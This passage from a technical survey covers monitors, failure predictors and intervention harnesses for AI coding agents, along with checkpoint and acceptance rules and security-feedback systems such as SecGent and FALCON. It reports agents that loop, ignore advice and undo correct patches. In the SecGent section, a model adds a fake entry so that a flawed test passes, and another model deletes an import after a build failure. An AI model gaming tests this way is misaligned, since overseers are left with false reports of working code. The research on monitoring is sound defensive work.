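- In 18 pairs, both runs are on the same task and have the same score. A tie counts as half, which adds 9.

The AUC is therefore 90/100, or 0.90. It is exactly 0.5 among runs of the same task, because the predictor cannot distinguish attempts that will fail from those that will succeed.

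In large collections of runs, nearly all the pairs are of the uninformative kind. More than 99.93% of the comparisons behind an ordinary AUC in this study involved different tasks or different models. The researchers therefore collected repeated attempts by the same model at the same task and calculated a second AUC from those alone. These are their results for SWE-agent with three Llama models:

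| Predictor | AUC, all runs | AUC, same model and task |
|---|---|---|
| Past failure rate, without looking at the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Monitor after 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| Monitor after 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Monitor after 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| Monitor after 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The monitor picks up some signal from the run itself, but slowly. Later rows exclude runs that had already ended, which could distort the trend, so the researchers also followed a fixed group of runs that all lasted at least ten turns. In that group, same-task AUC still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

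Prediction stayed at chance through turn 20 with a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. Across 17 models in another collection, the score was 0.832 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. Other methods did no better early on. Probes that read the model's internal activations averaged about 0.51 on two open models. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.50 after 20,000 tokens across 147,002 runs.

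Some published results look better than they should because the monitor makes its prediction at a set fraction of the run, such as a quarter of the way through. Locating that point requires knowing how long the run will be, and length is itself a clue to the outcome. One method that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt scored 0.630 at the 25% mark but 0.566 at a fixed turn, with about as much of the run to work from.

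They also simulated monitors of varying quality to find out how good one must be before stopping runs lets an agent solve more tasks with a fixed total of tokens. The monitor needed a same-task AUC of about 0.84 with 10 million tokens and 0.93 with 5 million, while real monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run. StopLoss's savings are compatible with this result because the simulation set a harder test than lowering the cost per solve. The monitor had to improve on a system that already chose its tasks by their likely success per token.

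StopLoss's data can't resolve this question because each agent attempted each task only once. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) analyzed such data, from runs by seven models on SWE-bench Verified, by estimating each task's difficulty from the share of 16 other models that failed it. This estimate alone predicted failure with an AUC of 0.92. Monitors that read the runs reached about 0.62 and added nothing measurable once the difficulty and the model were known.

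They also compared different models' runs on the same task. The monitors ranked the pair correctly 68–69% of the time when the generally weaker model had failed, but only 42% of the time, worse than guessing, when the stronger model had failed. The monitors had apparently learned to recognise the weaker models' style. Most were simple text classifiers, so a better monitor might detect more.

If the only goal is to save money, the reason a run is likely to fail hardly matters, because stopping work on a hopeless task is worthwhile either way. But a forecast based on the task's difficulty could be made before the first step, when stopping would save the whole cost of the run. Such a forecast is also not evidence that the agent has just taken a wrong turn.

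The best counterexample is a 0.6-billion-parameter monitor that Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*. They trained it partly on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task, matched for how far each run had got, so that it couldn't tell them apart by task difficulty alone. They also replayed the agents' commands and tested the intermediate patches to give the monitor examples of partial progress. It raises no alarm in the first 20 steps, which fits the finding that evidence about the run itself takes time to build up. With a target of 5% false alarms among successful runs, it saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four models. For the model with the 20.4% saving, a rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4%.

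### Why a failure score can't identify goal alternation

Predicting failure is different from recognising goal alternation. An agent can fail without ever reversing a decision, because it misunderstood the task, edited the wrong file or stopped too early. It can also alternate twice and then find a patch that meets both goals. StopLoss labels all failures the same way and marks the early steps of a successful run as CONTINUE, even those in which the agent alternated.

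Its three-step window is also too short, because one full cycle in the download example takes four steps. Three steps can show that a fix for one goal broke the other, but not that the agent has made the same trade before. The agent's written reasoning might mention the earlier trade ("put the slash check back"), but a monitor can't rely on that. The algorithm that counts switches between outcome pairs keeps the information needed here, because it records which goal each earlier revision satisfied.

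The training data has another gap, because a benchmark that tests only whether the program works will count an insecure patch as a success. A monitor trained on its results will learn to let such runs continue. To cover both goals, developers would have to label each run with its final outcome on both. Wang and colleagues came close when they recorded, for each intermediate patch, whether the broken behaviour now worked and whether everything that used to work still did. The first result improved their monitor, but the second, which would show regressions, made no significant difference, and they left it out. Regressions may be too rare in ordinary bug fixes for a monitor to learn much from them, and tasks in which safety and function conflict might give a different result.

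An alarm should also help decide what to do next. A failure score of 0.9 doesn't show the agent what to fix, whereas a record of three switches identifies the two tests in conflict and the revisions that satisfied each one. A failure score is more useful for runs that get stuck without switching back, such as ChatGPT-5's repairs to the whole PHP website. *Termination Lag* (2026) addresses a different problem, agents that keep working after their patch is correct. A monitor that checks only for signs of failure would not stop them.

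## Redirecting an agent while it is still running

An alarm is useful only if the harness can act on it before the budget runs out. When the alarm in the download example goes off, the agent has seven revisions left. The harness can send the agent a message that a developer wrote in advance, or ask a second model to read the run and write advice for this task. It can also refuse the agent's next action and ask for a different one, usually with a message explaining why. The duplicate-call blocker in the DeLoop study was a simple form of refusal.

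A fixed message takes almost no resources to send but can't address the details of the task. A second model can give advice specific to the task, though that advice may be wrong. Only refusing an action stops harm before the action takes effect, but refusal can also block a useful action by mistake.

Any intervention can also break a run that would have succeeded. Vasudev and colleagues, whose accurate critic lowered one model's success rate by 26 percentage points, express the trade-off as a formula. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails without help, *r* the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successes that it breaks. The success rate then changes by

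*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*.

In a pilot on ALFWorld, a simulated household, Qwen3-8B failed about 89% of its tasks. Intervening rescued about 12% of the failures and broke about 56% of the successes. The formula gives a gain of 4.5 points because there were so few successes to break. With the same *r* and *d*, an agent that fails only half of its tasks would lose 22 points.

### Periodic advice: SWE-PRM and Wink

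SWE-PRM, which a team led by Shubham Gandhi published in 2025, is an early system of this kind for coding agents. PRM stands for process reward model, a model that assesses intermediate steps instead of the final result. Every five steps, a second model checks the run against a list of typical problems, such as redundant exploration, loops of tool calls and failure to stop, and writes corrective feedback. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi and colleagues later trained small critics with a similar list of 12 error types.

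Wink, Meta's system, also checks at fixed intervals, but it doesn't make the agent wait:

1. Every few steps, the harness sends the run so far to an observer model. The agent keeps working in the meantime.
2. The observer looks for three kinds of misbehaviour: departing from the user's instructions, looping, and repeatedly failing to use a tool correctly.
3. After each of the agent's actions, the harness checks whether the observer has answered.
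4. If the observer has found a problem, the harness inserts its guidance into the agent's history as a system reminder, which the user doesn't see.

If an agent keeps rereading an unchanged file, for instance, the guidance tells it to use the contents already in its history.

Nanda and colleagues ran model-based classifiers on about 42,800 runs from five weeks of use at Meta. They found loops in 5.21% of the runs and at least one kind of misbehaviour in 29.2%. Of two models from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 followed instructions better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but had a higher loop rate (3.59% versus 2.18%). Developers may have given Opus harder tasks, so the difference need not come from the model itself.

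The researchers then examined 10,554 runs in which Wink had intervened:

| Problem | Recovered after one intervention | Recovered after several |
|---|---|---|
| Loops | 94.3% of 963 runs | 73.8% of 2,414 runs |
| All three kinds | 90.9% of 5,194 runs | 79.1% of 5,360 runs |

A model judged these recoveries by reading up to the next 15 steps. It counted a run as recovered if the misbehaviour had stopped and the agent was clearly making progress. When the researchers checked a few dozen verdicts by hand, about 86% of the recoveries were real. The high rate after one intervention is also partly a result of how runs are counted, because a run that goes wrong again tends to receive a second intervention and move to the other column. A recovered agent also did not necessarily finish its task. In the download example, an agent that stopped rereading a file but kept alternating between the two goals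 might well count as recovered.

Some of these agents would have recovered without help, and the table can't show how many. Two experiments with control groups give better estimates of the effect of guidance, and those estimates are much smaller. In the first, a shadow test, the observer checked every five steps in both groups, but the harness passed its guidance to the agent in only one group. The observer found misbehaviour in 18.6% of its checks without guidance and 15.1% with it.

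The second was a 15-day A/B test in which Nanda and colleagues turned Wink on for half of the live traffic. Tokens per session fell by 5.3%, and engineers had to step in 4.2% less often. The tool call failure rate fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. Sessions were also 4.3% shorter, but that difference could be due to chance. These reductions are modest, but they come from thousands of developers doing real work. The test didn't measure whether agents completed more tasks correctly.

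The researchers also read a sample of runs that did not recover. The most common reason, in 37% of them, was that the agent ignored the guidance. In another 22%, the agent ended the task too early. Some guidance also arrived after the agent had already solved the problem by itself, which is a drawback of working in the background.

### LivePlan: rules first, then advice

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, take a different approach. Their system, LivePlan, builds on Graphectory, the method described earlier that turns a run into a graph. Rules decide whether the agent is in trouble, and LivePlan asks a second model for advice only when a rule fires:

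1. The agent proposes an action, and the harness holds it back.
2. The rules check the run, including the proposed action, for ten kinds of trouble.
3. If no rule fires, the harness carries out the action.
4. If a rule fires, LivePlan selects a fixed message for that problem. If at least five steps have passed since the advisor model last wrote advice, it receives the task description, the recent steps, the previous advice and the fixed message. It then recommends a next step, not a new plan.
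5. If the problem is serious, the harness refuses the action and shows the agent the advice. After five refusals in a row, it lets the next action through so that the run can't stall. If the problem is mild, the harness carries out the action and adds the advice afterwards.

Serious problems are editing before finding the bug, finishing without a patch, submitting an untested patch, and looping in reasoning or actions. Mild ones are repeating an action and spending seven consecutive steps in the same phase of work. The researchers chose seven because the longest such stretch averaged 5.6 steps in successful runs and 7.6 in failed ones.

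In one task, DeepSeek-V3 wrote an incomplete patch and then got stuck on test scripts that wouldn't run. Without help, it ended the run at step 55 with the task unsolved. With LivePlan, the rule for prolonged testing fired at step 22, and the advisor suggested leaving the scripts alone and correcting the main logic. The agent submitted a working patch at step 33.

LivePlan would probably be less helpful in the download example. The agent switches between editing and testing, so neither phase lasts seven steps. If it also rewords its edits, the rules might detect only the repeated test command, and the fixed message would then describe the problem to the advisor as repetition. The advisor might still spot the conflict between the goals, but only if the recent steps it receives cover a full cycle.

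Liu and colleagues tested LivePlan on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro against three alternatives. One used the rules with fixed messages only. Another dropped the rules and had the advisor write advice every five steps. The third, SAGE, is an existing method in which the advisor reads a finished run and writes a new overall plan for a second attempt. GPT-5.2-Codex advised DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and MiniMax M3 advised MiniMax M2.5. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task:

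| Method | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 21.8%, $0.05 | 13.2%, $0.78 | 52.5%, $0.24 |
| New overall plan | 18.8%, $0.23 | 18.2%, $1.16 | 50.4%, $0.34 |
| Fixed advice | 25.0%, $0.11 | 18.9%, $0.98 | 54.2%, $0.23 |
| Periodic advice | 28.8%, $0.12 | 26.1%, $0.84 | 54.5%, $0.32 |
| LivePlan | 34.1%, $0.15 | 28.4%, $1.04 | 58.0%, $0.24 |

LivePlan solved the most tasks with every model, but it wasn't always the best value. Switching from periodic advice to LivePlan with Gemini added $20 per 100 tasks and solved about 2.3 more of them, or nearly $9 per extra solution. The same switch cost less than $0.60 per extra solution with DeepSeek-V3 and saved money with MiniMax M2.5.

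Giving the agent a new overall plan led to worse results than not intervening for two of the three models. In one case, Gemini received a plan to edit a file that didn't exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and ended the run without a patch, although it had solved the same task without the plan. A wrong recommendation for a single step does less damage, because the agent can move on.

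On SWE-bench Verified, the researchers compared LivePlan only with unaided runs. LivePlan raised the success rate by 11.2 points for DeepSeek-V3, 10.6 for Gemini and 5.0 for MiniMax M2.5.

### Should one model both judge and advise?

Liu and colleagues argue that the same model should not both decide whether a run is in trouble and write the advice. A model asked to do both will tend to find a problem even when there is none, and its advice can then derail a healthy run. They relate this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with the way a prompt frames a question.

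One of their runs with periodic advice shows the danger. At step 10, DeepSeek-V3 was looking at the code that contained the bug, but the advisor wrongly concluded that the agent hadn't found it and recommended more exploration. The advisor suggested a patch only after step 15, when the agent had already decided to finish.

The main evidence is a count of how outcomes changed compared with unaided runs. These are the totals for the three models on SWE-bench Pro, covering only tasks where the method intervened:

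| Method | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures |
|---|---|---|
| New overall plan | 63 | 60 |
| Fixed advice | 68 | 44 |
| Periodic advice | 99 | 44 |
| LivePlan | 92 | 11 |

Periodic advice rescued slightly more runs than LivePlan, so LivePlan did better because it turned fewer successes into failures. This fits the argument, but outcomes also vary by chance. Two unaided runs of the same agent differed in outcome on 12% to 20% of tasks. If such changes are equally common in both directions, rerunning the three agents unaided would turn about 60 successes into failures. The 44 losses with periodic advice therefore don't show that the advice did harm. LivePlan's 11 losses are surprisingly few, and the paper doesn't explain how LivePlan could prevent so many of the losses expected by chance.

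When the researchers kept only the tasks on which both unaided runs agreed, LivePlan still came first. Its lead over periodic advice shrank to seven tasks for DeepSeek-V3, five for MiniMax M2.5 and one for Gemini.

The comparison also changes several things at once, because removing the rules affects who judges the run, how often advice arrives and, apparently, whether the harness can refuse an action. For MiniMax M2.5, the periodic advisor intervened an average of 7.4 times per run, compared with 1.5 for LivePlan. Fewer interruptions alone might explain much of the difference. A direct test of the argument would keep the timing and the power to refuse the same, and vary only whether one model or two did the judging and advising.

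The periodic version also doesn't test SWE-PRM or Wink themselves, because Liu and colleagues had no working code for either. Their version intervened in nearly every run, whereas Wink inserts guidance only when its observer detects a problem.

A later paper, *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. It tests a monitor in which a single model both judges the run and writes the advice, comparing it with LivePlan on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the agent and GPT-5.2 was the monitor. The comparison used two harnesses: mini-swe-agent, in which the agent does everything through shell commands, and Moatless, which gives it 11 specialised tools.

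| Monitor | Solved in mini-swe-agent | Solved in Moatless |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 24.0% |
| LivePlan's rules with fixed messages | 24.0% | 25.7% |
| LivePlan | 26.7% | 35.3% |
| Advice every five steps | 34.0% | 30.7% |
| Cadence | 42.3% | 39.7% |

LivePlan beat periodic advice in Moatless but not in mini-swe-agent, probably because the purpose of a specialised tool call is easy to identify with rules, while a shell command can serve almost any purpose. Cadence solved the most tasks in both harnesses, though its lead over LivePlan in Moatless could be due to chance. One model can evidently do both jobs well, at least when it is much stronger than the agent it monitors.

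Rules also miss mistakes in reasoning. In another of the Cadence experiments, LivePlan's rules did not fire in 35 of 152 failed runs. In those runs, the agents had changed the wrong code, written faulty logic or fixed only part of the problem. Their actions looked normal, so a monitor would have had to understand the code to notice the mistakes.

### Refusing the next action

Cadence also provides the clearest evidence on refusal. At each check, the monitor either allows the proposed action and adds advice, or discards it and has the agent try again with the advice. The first check comes at step 5. Each time the monitor allows an action, the gap before the next check grows by two steps, up to a maximum of 20. A refusal resets the gap to five steps.

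With Cadence monitoring it, mini-swe-agent solved 35.0% of tasks when Cadence could only advise, 38.0% when Cadence refused the action at every check, and 42.3% when Cadence could choose between advising and refusing. The variable schedule of checks mattered less and mainly reduced token use. When Cadence could choose but checked at fixed intervals, the agent solved 42.0% of tasks with a check every five steps and 45.7% with a check every three.

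In one run, the agent had to change how Django deletes a record. Django has two code paths for this, and the agent had edited the one the task didn't use. When it tried to submit, Cadence blocked the submission and directed the agent to the other path while it could still change its code. The agent then solved the task.

Refusing an agent's actions helps only if the system judges correctly which ones to refuse. In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor, HiSentinel, to check every action before the harness carries it out. The training labels came from a model that could access how each run had continued, but in use the monitor receives only the past and the proposed action. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a 1.7-billion-parameter version raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's successes from 15 to 22.

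The researchers also rated each intervention. Of HiSentinel's 242 interventions, 109 helped, 106 made no difference and 27 did harm. For comparison, they ran SWE-PRM's method with an untrained model of the same size. Only three of its 284 interventions helped, and the agent's successes fell from 15 to 10. This shows that frequent advice from a weak model can be worse than none, but it is weak evidence of how SWE-PRM would perform with a strong model, because such a small model is poorly suited to writing advice without training.

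In the download example, the harness could refuse an edit that restores code that has already failed. It could find exact copies by comparing hashes. To catch a rewritten version of that code, it would need to run the tests before accepting a patch and reject any patch that breaks something that worked, as the next section explains.

### When to send advice

Vasudev and colleagues found that nearly all the harm on HotPotQA, a set of research questions, came from interventions in the first two steps. The agent often had the right answer already and abandoned it after the warning. A rule that blocked interventions before step 5 did about as well as their trained critic, though both did worse than leaving the agent alone.

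Waiting too long to advise a struggling agent also hurts its chances. Wang and colleagues took 155 tasks that mini-swe-agent had failed with GPT-5 mini and reran them with periodic advice. The agent solved 23.9% with advice every three steps and 14.2% with advice every 15. On tasks it had originally solved, it succeeded at least 88% of the time at every interval tested, so frequent advice helped little there and used more tokens. An alarm based on outcome pairs fits these results because it stays silent in healthy runs and can't fire before the agent has made several revisions.

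Agents can also stop following good advice. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied customer-service agents that received a diagnosis of their earlier failure before trying again. Almost all followed it at first. By the fifth tool call, 29% had violated one of its instructions, and by the thirteenth, about half had. Adding reminders and corrections during the second attempt repaired ten more of the 83 failed banking tasks.

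Coding agents show a similar weakness. In 284 failed runs with Cadence, the agent ignored the advice entirely in only 3%, but in 39% it accepted good advice and didn't fully carry it out. One of LivePlan's failures resembles the alternation in the download example. The advisor correctly listed five changes that a patch needed, and MiniMax M2.5 started on them but later decided that one of its edits was a mistake, reversed it and submitted an incomplete patch. When an agent is alternating between goals, the harness should therefore repeat the message after each new failed revision and after compacting the history.

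### How specific the advice should be

More detailed advice can help a lot if the advisor is strong. Gandhi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 advise Qwen3-32B, which solved 8.8% of SWE-bench Verified without help. General guidance raised this to 26.8%, and detailed guidance, which could include code and commands, raised it to 40.6%.

Much of that extra gain came from copying. With detailed guidance, the agent copied more than 30% of the lines in its patch from the advisor in 23 of 50 sampled tasks, compared with one task under general guidance. The advisor was in effect writing the patch, and a user willing to pay for that could let the stronger model do the whole task. For small critics, general guidance worked slightly better. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained to give general guidance raised Qwen3-32B to 13.8%, compared with 12.6% for one trained on detailed guidance.

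Explaining the suspected problem to an agent doesn't always work better than giving it a generic warning. In the question-answering experiments, Vasudev and colleagues replaced the generic warning with a short explanation written by the agent's own model. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it achieved without interventions. MiniMax M2.1's success rate fell from 36.7% to 24.7%, compared with 64.0% without interventions.

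An agent can perform better with advice and still get stuck in loops. With the critics trained by Gandhi and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B's success rate rose from 3.0% to 14.8%, but 94.4% of its runs contained a command repeated three times in a row, down from 98.6%. The share of runs in which it submitted anything rose from 58.4% to 99.6%. The critic reminded the agent to submit when its budget was running low, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

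The critics did break some loops. In one Django task, the agent kept running a text-editing command that added another copy of the same method each time. The critic pointed out the repetition and the unsuitable tool, and suggested rewriting the file another way, which solved the task. The advice worked because the critic explained why the repeated action could not succeed.

### A message for the download example

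After revision 3, the harness could send the agent this message:

> Your revisions are alternating between two goals. Revisions 1 and 3 blocked `../config` but also blocked `reports/june.pdf`. Revision 2 allowed both. Two tests must pass on the same version of the code: `download("reports/june.pdf")` returns the file, and `download("../config")` raises an error. Do not simply add or remove the slash check again. First explain what makes one request safe and the other unsafe. Then write one patch that passes both tests, and run them. If you think no patch can pass both, explain why before you edit anything.

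The message includes both tests, whereas the ordinary feedback included only the latest failure. Seeing both requests gives the agent a reason to look for a difference between them, which is where the files are located. The message doesn't state this difference, so it can't mislead the agent by stating a wrong one.

A developer could write most of the message as a template. The harness can fill in the first two parts without another model, using the test results and revision numbers in its record of outcome pairs. The phrase "the slash check" is harder to generate because the harness would have to identify what the agent keeps changing. It could show the last two edits instead.

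By contrast, the message "try something else" can encourage another round of the same loop. After revision 3, the agent's latest attempt was to reject slashes. If the only other idea it has considered is to allow them, "something else" means allowing them. LivePlan's fixed message about repetition has a similar weakness. It tells the agent to "think about a better action in the next step", and removing the check can easily look like a better action when the functional test has just failed.

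None of the studies in this section tested a message that tells the agent it is alternating and shows it both failing tests together. The closest evidence is Cheng's first experiment with course websites, in which many more security repairs succeeded on a second attempt, after the model had seen the results of both kinds of test. But those models were not in a loop, and the feedback may not explain all of the improvement.

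A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could save a run when the alarm goes off, then continue it from that point many times each with the full message, with "try something else" and with no message. They would then measure how often the next few revisions produce a patch that passes both tests. Starting every continuation from the same point would remove differences in task difficulty, and repeating each one would show how much of the result is due to chance.

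## Keeping what works while the agent revises

An agent can ignore even a good message, or follow it and break something else. The harness can limit the damage by keeping a checkpoint, a saved version of the code that passed stated checks. It replaces the checkpoint only when a new version does better, and otherwise restores the checkpoint.

### Agents that find a correct patch and lose it

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior through Agent Trajectories*, studied about 154,000 runs by 38 models. On SWE-bench Verified, they compared the code after each edit with patches known to pass the tests, most of them from other successful runs at the same task. Write *F* for the set of lines that the agent has added or deleted so far, and *F*\* for those in a known patch. The distance to that patch is

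*D* = 1 − |*F* ∩ *F*\*| / |*F*\*|,

and the researchers always use the closest patch. *D* is 1 before the first edit and 0 once the agent's changes include every line of a correct patch.

In one run, Gemini 3 Flash had to rewrite a function in Django. Its first edit, 15% of the way through the run, matched a correct patch exactly, so *D* fell to 0. At 46%, it replaced the patch with a longer conditional check that shared only one of the 12 changed lines, and *D* rose to 0.92. It refined the check in three more edits, and the run failed.

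Going backwards isn't always a mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro fixed a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, then deliberately removed the fix to see how the original code behaved. This led it to another bug in the same file, and it ended the run with both fixed. In successful runs, 14.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's edits that changed *D* increased it, compared with 9.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.3% for GPT-5.4, yet all three models solved 80% to 81% of the tasks. A harness that forbade every reversal would interfere with a lot of successful work. *D* also rises while an agent switches from one good patch to another, because it compares only text.

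Losing a correct patch for good is less common. In *Termination Lag*, between 1% and 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch ended with an incorrect one. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 914 failed runs in which SWE-agent had edited the right functions but submitted a wrong patch. In 97 of these, an edit shared more than half its text with the reference patch, but a later edit overwrote or damaged it. In another 266, the agent edited the right file at least three times, and none of those edits survived.

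Only five of the 914 runs had contained the exact reference patch at some point, and all five versions passed when Kim and colleagues resubmitted them. Checkpoints could therefore have saved at least five runs in this sample, and possibly more, because a correct patch doesn't have to match the reference. The researchers found these versions by comparing them with the reference patch, but a harness in ordinary use doesn't have one and has to rely on tests.

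### Accepting only revisions that lose nothing

A harness with tests for both goals can work like this:

1. It saves the current code as the checkpoint and records which tests pass.
2. The agent prepares its revision in a separate copy.
3. The harness runs all the functional and security tests on the copy.
4. If the copy passes every test that the checkpoint passed and at least one more, it becomes the new checkpoint. Otherwise the harness discards it and shows the agent which tests failed.

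The harness accepts the proposal when it passes every test that the checkpoint passes and at least one more.

The harness has to check old goals as well as the latest one because agents often satisfy a new request while something older stays broken. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), agents implemented newly requested behaviour on the first attempt in 77.3% of cases. But after agents received an explicit report of what had failed, only 15.4% of cases reached fully correct code within the two revisions allowed.

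Running every test can take too long in a large project. *PerfAgent* (2026), a system in which agents make existing code faster, uses a tool that selects only the tests affected by the agent's changes. This cut the number of tests by 66% to 99% on one benchmark and by 47% to 98% on another.

In the download example, the draft is the first checkpoint, with the outcome pair pass/fail:

| Proposal | Outcome pair | Decision | Checkpoint afterwards |
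|---|---|---|---|
| Reject every slash | fail/pass | Discard | Draft |
| Reject every name that includes a folder | fail/pass | Discard | Draft |
| Resolve the path, then check the folder | pass/pass | Accept | Careful patch |

The saved code can no longer alternate, and the user gets code that does at least as well on the tests as the draft. But the agent can still waste its whole budget on new versions of the slash check, so the harness should also send it the message that shows both tests together.

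The rule's main weakness is that it can reject a useful intermediate step. Suppose the agent has the right idea but gets the comparison wrong:

```python
path = (ROOT / name).resolve()
if path.parent != ROOT:
    raise PermissionError(name)
```

This code refuses `../config`, but it also refuses `reports/june.pdf`, because that file's immediate folder is `/srv/files/reports`. Changing the condition to `not path.is_relative_to(ROOT)` would complete the patch. But the code as written has the outcome pair fail/pass, the same as the slash check, so the harness discards both. If the agent has to start again from the draft each time, it may still be at pass/fail when the budget runs out. The rule protects whichever goal the first version happened to meet, so it would have held a run that began with the slash check at fail/pass.

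In Cheng's second study, ChatGPT-5 successfully repaired the PHP assignments and uploads module after a first round that produced secure but only half-working code. A harness that strictly applied this rule would have discarded the code that led to the successful repair.

A milder version lets the agent make several revisions in the separate copy before the harness decides. The checkpoint stays safe, and the agent can finish a half-built idea or try an experiment like Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The number of revisions needs a limit, such as three, or the agent could alternate between goals inside the copy. None of the studies in this section compares this version with the strict one.

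Developers can also give one goal priority. If an insecure download function must never reach users, the harness can block delivery of any version, including the checkpoint, that fails the security test.

### SecGent: a strict rule for secure and working code

Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, tested the strict rule as part of SecGent, a system that writes and repairs short functions:

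1. SecGent searches a public catalogue of 944 types of software weakness for the five most relevant to the task.
2. A model writes one functional test and one security test before any code exists. These tests then stay fixed.
3. The coding model writes the function. It sees the five descriptions but not the tests.
4. The harness runs both tests. If either fails, the model receives the error messages and proposes a repair, at most twice.
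5. The harness keeps a repair only if it makes a failing test pass and doesn't make a passing test fail.

Four open models and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each wrote five versions of 119 functions, 2,975 programs in total. The functions came from CWEval, a benchmark in five programming languages. CWEval has its own tests for both goals, which the researchers used only to judge the results.

In one task, a C++ function had to redirect users only to addresses within `example.com`. The first version Gemma 4 wrote refused the attacker's address `example.com.attacker.com`, but it also refused the legitimate `music.example.com`, so it failed the functional test. After the model corrected the comparison, the function passed that test and still passed the security test.

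SecGent tried to repair 1,292 programs and kept a repair for 291 of them. By CWEval's tests, 71 of the 291 went from failing at least one goal to meeting both, 11 went from meeting both to failing at least one, and the other 209 didn't change in this respect.

Of the 58 programs that became secure, 48 also became functional in the same repair, and 30 of those 48 had not built before. Code that doesn't run fails both of CWEval's tests, so getting it to run counts as a security gain. Only ten programs became secure without a functional gain. The study therefore provides little evidence about cases like the start of the download example, where the code works and the agent has to fix a vulnerability without breaking it.

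Ten of the 11 regressions got through because SecGent's own tests were wrong or incomplete. One task asked for a function that lists the contents of a directory. The generated test also expected the directory's own name in the list, so the model added a fake entry, and the harness kept the repair. In five other cases, the security test rewarded unsafe behaviour. In two more, the repair rejected every header value that contained a space. This fix was too broad in the same way as rejecting every slash, and the rule let it through because the functional test had tried only `en-US`, not valid values with spaces such as `gzip, deflate`. The eleventh regression followed a build failure in SecGent's test environment. Sonnet 5.5 responded by removing the import of a database driver, and the repaired program failed both of CWEval's tests.

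For the open models, repairs raised the average share of programs that met both goals by about two percentage points, to 71.6%. For Sonnet 5.5, they raised the share from 89.4% to 92.1%. Without SecGent, the open models averaged 51.7% and Sonnet 5.5 reached 81.2%, so most of the improvement came from better first versions. Al Mamun and Uddin compared repair with no repair but didn't test repair without the acceptance rule, so their results can't show how many losses the rule prevented.

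### FALCON: feedback with a working attack

A model that writes a security test has to predict what the correct program should do, and it can get this wrong. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, avoid the prediction. Their system, FALCON, attacks the agent's code and then judges what happened:

1. An attacker model writes five to ten scripts for each function, method or class that the agent changed. Each script calls the code with a hostile input and leaves out the expected result.
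2. The harness runs the scripts and records what the code does. It discards scripts that fake an attack, for example by replacing the function they claim to test. In repository tasks, such checks removed 11% of the scripts.
3. A verifier searches the record for crashes and for 21 signs of a successful attack, such as a planted secret in the output. A language model judges the unclear cases.
4. If an attack succeeded, the agent receives the input, the record and the reason, and revises its patch. FALCON checks the code up to five times.

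In the download example, the agent would receive the input `../config` and a record showing that the function returned the file. Such a record is easier to judge than code. GPT-5.2 was right 88% of the time when judging recorded behaviour and 61% when reading the source code.

Le and colleagues tested FALCON on SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks in real Python repositories with separate functional and security tests. These are the shares of tasks that passed, averaged over the harnesses SWE-agent, OpenCode and Claude Code:

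| Model | Functional pass rate, without → with FALCON | Security pass rate, without → with FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.1% → 46.6% | 12.4% → 17.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.8% → 71.0% | 20.3% → 25.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.5% → 63.6% | 19.0% → 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.9% → 82.6% | 20.8% → 24.9% |

Security improved by three to five points with no visible loss of function. The functional gains are small enough to be chance, but function fell in only one of the 12 combinations of model and harness, and by a single task. About three quarters or more of the tasks still failed on security. The table lists the two rates separately, so it doesn't show how many individual patches gained on one goal and lost on the other.

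FALCON's check covers only security, so it doesn't stop a repair from breaking a feature. Also, if a later repair attempt fails, the harness keeps the last version it checked, which may not be the best one. An acceptance rule with functional tests could fix this.

Before adding such a rule, a developer needs to know whether its tests measure the right thing. Le and colleagues compared four kinds of security feedback on CWEval, with GPT-5.4 mini revising its code over five rounds. The table shows changes in percentage points:

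| Source of feedback | Programs it judged secure | Programs that met both goals in hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL, a program that scans source code | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| A model that reads the source code | +16.0 | 0 |
| Model-written security tests with expected results | +11.8 | −1.7 |

A harness that relied on the tests in the last row would have recorded steady progress while the code got slightly worse. SecGent's tests also contain expected results, but its repairs helped overall. This might be because SecGent wrote its tests before the code existed, or because it also checked functionality.

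Even FALCON's feedback can lead the agent to make a good program worse. Between the fourth and fifth rounds, the number of C++ programs that met both goals fell from 19 to 18 out of 21.

### When another revision lowers the chance of correct code

Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, work out when it is better to leave the code alone. The answer depends on three probabilities:

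- *q* is the chance that the current code is correct.
- α is the chance that a revision repairs incorrect code.
- β is the chance that a revision breaks correct code.

Code is correct after the revision if it was correct and survived, or if it was incorrect and the revision repaired it. The new chance is therefore

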